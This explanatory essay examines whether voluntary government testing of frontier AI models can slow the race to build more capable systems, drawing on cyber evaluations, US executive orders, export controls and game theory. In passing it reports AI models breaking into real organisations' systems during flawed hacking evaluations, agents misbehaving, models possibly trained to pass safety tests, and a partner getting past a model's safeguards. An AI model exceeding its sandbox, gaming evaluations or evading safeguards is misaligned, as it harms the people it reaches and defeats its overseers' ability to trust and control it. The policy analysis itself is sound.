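# Whether voluntary AI evaluation regimes can constrain a race toward more capable AI systems

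## What AI evaluations measure and when a testing regime is voluntary

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Since 2023, governments and outside groups have tested many of these models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, mostly by agreement with the companies. The companies are competing to build more capable models, and people disagree about whether this testing can slow that competition or only measure the models it produces.

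Suppose a government tester finds that an unreleased model can take over a whole simulated company network without human help. The developer planned to release the model in three weeks, and its closest rivals are about six weeks behind. Under a voluntary agreement, the tester reports the finding and the developer decides whether to add safeguards, postpone the release, go ahead on schedule, or keep the model for its own staff. The government can ask for a delay, but it needs a legal power from outside the agreement to require one. The rivals may never hear about the result, and they keep training.

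### From training to release

To train a frontier model, a developer first uses computers to adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text and other data well. Further training rewards the model for following instructions and finishing tasks such as writing working software. The developer saves copies, called checkpoints, during training, and a tester with access can test one long before the model is finished.

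Once a checkpoint is useful, the company's own staff can start working with it, which is called internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among models that appear to have been deployed internally before release, and notes that a company may also keep a model in-house permanently. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, describe developers increasingly using their best internal models to automate AI research and development, with limited outside oversight. A model that no one outside the company has examined can therefore help build its successor.

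Release is the last stage, and selected partners sometimes get access before the public does. Most leading developers sell access and keep the parameters private. Others publish the parameters as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and the developer cannot take back.

Testers can step in at any of these points, and the choice matters. A test during training could still affect whether training continues, although the model will have changed by the time anyone reads the report. Pre-deployment testing, which evaluates a finished or nearly finished model before its public release, comes after the developer has paid for the training and perhaps after its researchers have started using the model. Testing after release can catch what earlier tests missed, but by then users also have the model. Outsiders see least of the period between training and release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in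 AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts AI with medicine, where drug companies must send the US regulator their trial protocols and results before and during testing. A company that uses a new model internally generally discloses nothing comparable.

### One evaluation, from task to judgement

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. A good example is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body. Claude Mythos Preview was then Anthropic's newest model.

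For the task, AISI built a simulated corporate network and a 32-step attack on it, running from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. The testers told the model to attack, gave it network access, and let it make ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and a token budget is roughly a limit on how long it may work.)

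Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average is more useful for comparing models, but complete successes matter more for judging danger because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts give about an 83% chance of at least one takeover. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert someone.

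From this score, AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once someone had got it inside. It would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended network, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. These judgements depend on how closely the simulation resembles real conditions, and reasonable experts could reach different conclusions.

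AISI did not try to tell Anthropic what to do about the judgement. It advised organisations to protect their networks by installing security updates, controlling access and keeping logs. Any capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous capability that calls for extra safeguards, has to come from a law or from the developer's own safety framework, the published policy that sets out what the company tests for and how it will respond.

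The April simulation soon stopped being difficult, and by December AISI had a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Again, nobody was defending the network, and this time a setup error also gave the model a head start.

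AISI ran those tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. This is common and sensible practice, because the testers want to know what the model can do rather than what the public version will do. A frightening result therefore does not by itself show that the public version is dangerous.

### Why a low score may reflect a weak test

Mythos Preview failed a second AISI simulation in April, which was built around industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office IT part of the network, so the failure was little evidence of how well it could handle industrial equipment. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, and it solved both simulations.

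Testers call the work of getting a model to show what it can do "elicitation". The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out and what the same model could do with better tools, better instructions or more time. *Frontier Lag* (2026) credits the idea to two evaluation groups, Apollo Research and METR. METR found that changes in elicitation made much more difference than moving from one model version to the next on certain tasks that required a model to act over many steps.

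At AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured one part of this gap, the token budget. They ran models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and tracked success as the budget grew. If attempt *i* first succeeds after κᵢ tokens, then the score at budget *t* is simply the share of attempts for which κᵢ ≤ *t*. A conventional test reports a single point on that curve. On five of the benchmarks they compared the usual published budget with a larger one:

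| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | computer tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
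| HealthBench | medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

So a larger token budget sometimes raises scores a lot and sometimes hardly at all, and the gains on the mathematics and expert-knowledge tests also varied widely from model to model. The other two benchmarks tested hacking. On one of them, a set of 71 short exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their maximum scores remain unknown. Newer models also scored higher at large budgets, so a test with a small, fixed budget may increasingly understate progress as models improve.

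*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) mentions more mundane causes of failure, such as models refusing the task, running into CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots), or losing their work to infrastructure faults. It also warns of the opposite error, where a high score can overstate how useful a model is in practice, because a task precise enough to be a benchmark is also precise enough to train on.

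For dangerous capabilities, though, a low score is more likely to mislead than a high one. A model that takes over a simulated network can take over that network, however unrealistic the simulation, whereas a model that fails might have succeeded with another hour. Evaluations are therefore much better at establishing that a danger exists than at ruling one out, yet a regime that lets a model through because of low scores relies on evaluations to rule danger out.

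### What a regime can do with a result

An evaluation regime is a standing arrangement that determines who tests which models, when, with what access, and what follows from the result. It can do five different things.

An evaluation can inform a government or the developer about what a model can do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs such evaluations under agreements that support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. An evaluation can also be used to warn people who might get hurt, as AISI did when it advised network owners.

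A testing regime can delay a release, either for a fixed period or until the developer has fixed a problem. The delay may be voluntary or mandatory. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access. An earlier draft would have required a 90-day review, according to The Next Web.

A testing regime can block a release, but only if someone other than the developer has the power to refuse approval and maintain that refusal. It can also limit development by restricting training or internal deployment. For example, it could cap the computing power used for training, or bar companies from using a model for AI research until it has passed certain tests.

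These differences are large in the case of the tester and the simulated network. Informing and warning do not change the developer's timetable. A 30-day delay would use up most of a six-week lead if rivals did not also have to wait, so the developer has an obvious reason to refuse. Blocking the release keeps the model from the public and costs the company revenue, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one. Only a limit on development would directly constrain work inside the company.

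### Voluntary and binding, compliance and restraint

A regime is voluntary if developers choose to enter it and can leave without legal penalty. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June 2026 the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models for government review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. Meta was free not to sign. Staying out is the most visible option, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that a company can also join and do nothing, do part of what it promised, or do it in a way that nobody can verify.

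A binding constraint is a limit that a developer cannot drop at will, because someone else can detect a breach and impose a penalty that outweighs the gain. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic shut off both for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group that included cyber defenders, as Fortune (2026) reported. The order restricted who could use two existing models but did not limit how capable the next one could be.

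The line between voluntary and mandatory testing can blur in practice. A company that has watched a rival lose its best product overnight may not feel very free to decline a "voluntary" review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects industry compliance, and notes that the voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out. President Trump called a September 2026 pact with AI companies "morally binding", but it is voluntary by the definition above. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* noted that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

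Compliance means doing what one promised, whether or not the promise changed anything. Restraint means going slower or stopping earlier than one otherwise would have. A company that publishes every promised safety report but never slows down is complying without restraint. Restraint is also possible without a promise, as when a company holds a model back for a month because its own tests were alarming.

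Compliance is easier to check than restraint, but it can still be difficult. Wang and colleagues had to turn eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators because the original wording gave no clear standard for success. Checking restraint requires comparing what a company did with what it would have done without the commitment. A company might release a model late out of caution, or because of a chip shortage or a bug. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose what they did about each commitment, partly so that outsiders can learn whether it changed the companies' behaviour. If members of a regime commit only to testing and reporting, they could all comply fully without slowing the race.

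### Main voluntary schemes, 2023 to 2026

- **July 2023:** Seven companies sign the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*; nine more join by July 2024.
- **October 2023:** The G7 countries issue an International Code of Conduct for AI developers.
- **November 2023:** The first AI safety summit, in Britain, produces the Bletchley Declaration, with 28 signatories by MeriTalk's count.
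- **May 2024:** Companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- **August 2024:** Anthropic and OpenAI agree to give the US government access to major new models before and after release.
- **February 2026:** The New Delhi Declaration endorses voluntary measures led by industry.
- **May 2026:** Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements with CAISI.
- **June 2026:** The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets out a voluntary framework for early government access.
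- **August 2026:** The White House finalises its voluntary cyber tests, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*.
- **September 2026:** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

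## What government testing reveals and whether that can stop development

The main case against relying on voluntary tests is that they let a government see what companies are building without giving it any way to stop them. It has five premises:

1. Testing produces information about what a model can do.
2. That information slows a developer only if someone has both the power and the motive to act on it.
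3. In a voluntary regime, the developer keeps that power.
4. Competition weakens the developer's motive to use it.
5. Pre-deployment tests happen after the capability exists, and by then the developer may already be using the model internally.

The conclusion is that testing alone does not stop development.

A developer whose motive to slow down has weakened might still do so after an alarming result, so the premises strictly support only the conclusion that nobody can rely on developers to slow down. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as power. If power means the legal right to forbid a release, the argument is hard to fault. But customers, employees, voters and government buyers can all punish a developer for a release, and if that counts too, the developer is less free in practice to ignore a result than it is in law.

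Critics tend to make only part of this argument. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that the evaluation group METR is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR is too small and too close to the company socially. Gyges was criticizing a plan to place METR's evaluators inside Anthropic, but the authority of a government tester that needs the company's consent is just as revocable. Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026) supports early testing but warns against pretending that voluntary commitments alone can govern frontier AI. It calls on Congress to define which systems need review, for which risks and by what deadline.

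Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees with part of the argument. In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that the government should have the power to "block or deter deployment" of models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He would have little reason to ask for that power if voluntary testing already provided it.

Amodei also rejects the claim that competition mostly erodes caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a long reply to a critic in which Amodei defends a "race to the top": a company at the frontier shows that it can build the technology responsibly, and this raises the bar for the whole industry. As evidence he lists safety decisions that cost Anthropic money, including its delay of Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were real but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic's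 hand in several cases. (Formal models of racing, covered in the next section, give conditions under which either side could be right.)

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, worries instead that early government review might slow new products down to "the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley", according to Forbes. If he is right, testing would slow development, which he considers a drawback. But his warning applies much more to mandatory review, where companies must wait their turn, than to a voluntary scheme they can leave.

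### What CAISI's tests have produced

The main American tester is CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and by November 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models. NIST also says that developers frequently provide versions with weakened or missing safeguards, that evaluators from other agencies can take part, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. There is little doubt that testing gives the government information it would otherwise lack.

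CAISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI has also uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched, according to Forbes. This is the arrangement's main benefit, since criminals can't exploit a flaw that has already been fixed. But a company usually wants to fix security flaws in its own product. It is harder to get a company to act on a result that it could address only by giving up its lead, and NIST's announcement mentions no model that a test delayed or stopped. That is weak evidence, since the government might keep such a case quiet. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

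The argument's second premise requires a government to have both power and motive, and it could lack the motive even if Congress gave it the power. NIST lists a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of the agreements, and an official watching a race with China may well regard a high score on a hacking test as good news. CAISI's staff may also be unable to keep their technical judgements apart from such concerns. According to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, the White House had recently asked them to report informally to one of its offices, which raised worries about their independence.

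### What Executive Order 14409 allows

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that was supposed to make this kind of testing more regular. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers frontier models and gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary framework around it.

Under Section 3(a), agencies develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model qualified without learning exactly why.

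The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. This would make the results more reliable, but it would not give anyone more power to act on them.

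Under the framework in section 3(b), developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as covered. This is the only part of section 3 that applies before a model is finished, and it partly answers the complaint that tests come too late, although the developer decides when to ask. Developers could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". They could work with the government to choose those partners, which would use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

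The 30-day clause sets a maximum, so a company could offer five days. The period ends when the model is released to partners, so the government may see it well before the public does. But if a company plans no outside release, the period never has to begin, however much the company's own researchers use the model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of 15 July, describes one such model, the unreleased Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Outsiders can examine internal use if companies let them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That assessment was a private pilot by invitation, and nothing in section 3 requires a government equivalent.

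Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing a model. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) concludes that the administration wanted visibility without a formal approval process. But the clause limits only section 3, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers alone, so the Commerce Department could order Anthropic to cut off foreign users ten days later without contradicting the executive order. Section 5 also creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

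Under Section 3, the only consequence of designation is the offer of access. Section 2 gives agencies much more to do: protect federal networks, help hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools, and set up a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. The government's plan for a model that is dangerously good at hacking is therefore mostly to secure the systems it might attack. This is reasonable if rivals are a few weeks behind, since it works whether or not the developer shows restraint, but it does nothing to slow development of the next model.

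The framework remains hard to judge. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that agencies finished it by the August deadline. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it. CBS News (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. By then a coalition from the left and right was asking for its release, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the big companies had read it while open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

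The secret framework may contain firmer promises than the order does, but outsiders cannot check whether anyone keeps them. Developers have also been asked to let US agencies test new models before Britain's AISI does. AISI publishes detailed results and the NSA's benchmark is classified, so agreeing would probably delay the public's first independent look at a new model.

### A dangerous result on day 10

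Suppose a developer gives the government a model 30 days before its planned release to a group of banks and utilities. With 20 days left, testers find that it can take over well-defended corporate networks cheaply and without human help.

| Party | What it may lawfully do |
|---|---|
| Developer | Release on schedule, postpone, add safeguards, shelve the model, or keep using it to build the next one |
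| NSA director | Designate the model as covered, share the assessment, and ask for a delay |
| CAISI | Continue testing, brief other agencies, and suggest fixes |
| Cyber defence agencies | Order civilian agencies to secure their networks, and help infrastructure operators do the same |
| Commerce Department | Try to restrict foreign access through export controls, and defend that in court |
| Government buyers | Refuse to buy the model, or make safeguards a condition of buying it |
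| Banks and utilities | Decline early access, or use it to find and fix their own weaknesses |
| Rival developers | Carry on, probably without hearing about the result |
| Congress | Hold hearings or pass a law, though hardly within 20 days |

Section 3 doesn't rule out any of the developer's choices, though contracts or state laws might rule out some. Apart from the developer, only the Commerce Department can do more than ask, prepare or apply pressure, and its power comes from export law.

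An "is informed" letter is a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department had mostly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein describes the June letter to Anthropic as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The restriction applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

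The two sides disagree about what led to it. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. On either account, asking did not work, and the government got its way only by using a power from outside the voluntary scheme.

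The government may not have had that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the letter's legal basis novel and uncertain. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it involves a "release" of the technology. Fable's users never see its parameters or source code, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also restricted foreigners from every country, though the regulation it cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and by 1 July the government had lifted the controls, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

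A letter on day 10 would work differently because the model would have no public users yet. It could prevent a foreign launch and take the model away from foreign staff. Commerce would probably have a stronger case than it did in June, because employees who handle the parameters themselves do receive the technology, and the developer could not use the exemption for software already in wide circulation. But American employees could keep working on the model and its successor, and a developer that could reliably check nationality could still sell to Americans. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

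Now suppose the model is mediocre at hacking but can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. It might never enter the 30-day window, because the classified benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. CAISI could still find the danger, since its agreements concern national security risks in general.

Commerce, however, might be on firmer legal ground. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the law lets Commerce impose a licence requirement on activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. That description fits a model that helps make a virus much better than one that finds software bugs. The voluntary framework, by contrast, covers only hacking. Even then, export controls would do little to stop an American from misusing the model at home.

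Biological attacks are also harder to defend against than cyberattacks. A bank can install security updates in 20 days, and the order creates a system for distributing them. The order creates no equivalent system for biology, and 20 days is not long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. If the developer will not hold the model back, early warning is therefore much less useful for a biological danger than for a cyber one.

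### Pressure from outside the agreement

A developer with the legal right to release a dangerous model may be unable to do so in practice if the release would ruin the company. A bad test result could embarrass the developer publicly, turn its staff against the release, drive away customers, lose it government contracts, expose it to lawsuits, or lead lawmakers to act.

The Fable shutdown is good evidence for this view. According to Anthropic's statement, as summarised by MLex, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Within days of the government learning of the finding, Anthropic's two newest models were offline around the world. The information clearly led to restraint, but it came from a private test after the model's release, and an export-control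 letter caused the shutdown.

Publicity and staff pressure seem to matter too. Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. A later section discusses how much they slowed. Government testing can create most of these pressures only if other people learn the result. Customers cannot react to a classified score. Employees often can, but they are likely to know about a dangerous capability before the government does, so the government's test adds little. Public testing of the kind AISI does should create more pressure than a confidential briefing.

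Liability is more doubtful. A written warning from a government tester could help an injured person prove that the developer knew about a danger, if the person's lawyers could get hold of it, but access under section 3 comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. Any damages would also come after the harm. And if a bad result can lead to lawsuits, bad publicity or lost contracts, a company has a reason to avoid testing when it is free to do so. More serious consequences therefore make the regime more effective against companies that take part, but also discourage companies from taking part.

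The remaining possibility is that test results lead to new laws, and Claude Mythos is the obvious case to examine. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) dates Anthropic's discovery of the model's hacking ability to March 2026 or earlier. In April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access so they could prepare their defences. In May CAISI signed its three new agreements and the 90-day draft of the executive order circulated. The White House postponed the signing after industry complained about overregulation, and Trump signed the 30-day version on 2 June.

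Mythos very probably affected the order's timing and its focus on hacking. Washington Technology calls the model a major driver of the government's discussions and says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber added to the alarm. Forbes makes a similar point about the May agreements, which came from an administration that had spent much of the previous year dismantling its predecessor's AI safety programme. But the idea was not new. The Congressional Research Service finds that several of the order's tasks resemble those in President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had rescinded, and the first testing agreements date from 2024. It seems most likely that Mythos revived a policy that the administration would otherwise not have pursued.

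This is strong support for the view that information matters, because an alarming capability changed American policy in about three months. But the public learned about Mythos mainly from Anthropic's own announcement and AISI's published tests, and there is no public sign that a confidential CAISI result was decisive. The new policy also consisted largely of more voluntary testing. It cut the proposed review period by two-thirds and included an explicit statement that no licensing system was being created. The government did not claim a power to block releases even after a model was able to take over a simulated corporate network, so it is unclear what test result would lead it to do so.

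### Whether the government's buying power makes testing compulsory

The US government is a large customer as well as a tester, and it could make cooperation a condition of doing business. A company that hopes to sell to the Pentagon has reason not to be the only one that refuses a test. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the framework was truly voluntary among the open questions.

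The government has also shown that it will punish a supplier, which a developer would be unwise to ignore when weighing a "voluntary" request. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a move Rozenshtein called legally dubious in June. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one, and that a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation.

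So testing is only partly voluntary, at least for companies that want federal business. But this pressure is much better at getting companies to take part than at getting them to slow down, because taking part is easy and slowing down might lose them their lead. The government is also a customer that wants the models delivered on time. A presidential memorandum signed three days after the order directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service.

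In the Pentagon dispute, the government's buying power worked against caution, because the government was punishing Anthropic for wanting more limits on its own product. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), the dispute began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

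The pressure is also unpredictable. Rozenshtein notes that the administration reportedly had no plans to apply similar export controls to other models with comparable hacking ability. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that Anthropic objected to the process in a public statement, saying that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process. If companies cannot tell which capability will bring a letter from Commerce, they have a strong incentive to stay on good terms with officials but only a weak one to stay below any particular level of capability.

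### When a test misses the danger

The discussion so far has assumed that the test is accurate. If it is not, a voluntary regime could be worse than having none, because a pass may persuade people to drop precautions they would otherwise have kept.

Testing models for danger helps only if people do not relax too much after a model passes. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 14 of them. The other 6 pass along with the 80 harmless models, so about 7% of the models that pass are dangerous, down from 20% before testing. But the developer also has a safeguard that stops nine in ten attacks, and switches it off for any model that passes. If the developer had kept the safeguard and skipped the test, the 20 dangerous models would do about as much damage as 2 unprotected ones. With the test and no safeguard, the developer releases 6 unprotected dangerous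 models, even if it holds back all 14 that failed.

METR's reviews of Anthropic give some idea of how far current methods can be trusted. METR is a private group, but it has had a closer look than most outsiders. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk, as of July, was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version,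 they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

If a model is safe mainly because it is not very capable, that reassurance lasts only until the company trains a better one, which is what the company is in business to do. The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says none of its conclusions changed during Anthropic's review.

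METR had much more access for its next project, on how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but it means that competition limits both what a developer does about a test's results and what the public can learn from them.

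Developers can also be wrong about their own safeguards. Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the automated filters meant to stop its models from helping with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anyone who relied on the filters then, including a government tester, would have overestimated how well they worked.

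The tests themselves can go wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, when it was gathering material for METR and came across transcripts it had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Outside review helped, since preparing for it exposed the mistake, but the incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

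Hacking is also easier to test than other risks, because a model either takes over the network or does not. Cotra points out that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. She argues that developers should publish their evidence about risk so that outside researchers can work out a good standard. Executive Order 14409 does not help much with this, because its benchmark is classified and covers only hacking.

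## How competition affects a developer's choice of caution

Critics of voluntary testing assume that competition weakens a developer's motive to slow down. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built mathematical models of when this is true. In these models, several developers are in a race when they want the same reward, each does better by being ahead, and caution takes time or resources that could have gone into speed. How cautious a developer should be then depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

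### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

Suppose developers A and B must each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other has decided. They may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing, whatever the other does. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

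Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows down, A gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. So A should race whatever B does, and B should race too because it faces the same payoffs. They end up with 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had slowed down.

Now suppose racing alone is worth 2 instead of 5, perhaps because it would probably cause a disaster. This makes the game a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together.

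| Stag hunt | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. A's payoff is 3 if both slow down, 2 if only B does, 1 if both race, and 0 if only A slows down. A therefore does best by matching what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 3*p* to A on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so A should slow down if *p* is above one half. The worse it is to be left behind, the more confident A must be that B will slow down. If slowing down alone gave A −3 instead of 0, *p* would have to be above 0.8.

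In a stag hunt, assurance may be enough. If a trusted inspector can tell each developer that the other is slowing down, both will want to slow down and nobody has to punish anyone. Most capability evaluations are a poor substitute for that inspector, because they measure what a nearly finished model can do and reveal little about how fast the company is building the next one. (A later section covers agreements that might supply better assurance.)

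In a prisoner's dilemma, the inspector's report that B is slowing does not help, because A's best response is still to race. For A to slow, the payoffs have to change. With the numbers above, a penalty of more than 2 points for racing would make slowing the better choice whatever the rival does.

An evaluation can sometimes change the payoffs by itself. If both developers conclude from a test that racing alone is much more dangerous than they had thought, the payoff of 5 in the first table might fall to 2, making the game a stag hunt. A reassuring result could have the opposite effect.

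It isn't obvious which game the leading companies are in. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause that all his competitors were certain to join. "I think so," he said. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes these answers to suggest that each company would slow down if its rivals did. The answers are weak evidence, though, because executives risk very little by supporting a pause that nobody expects.

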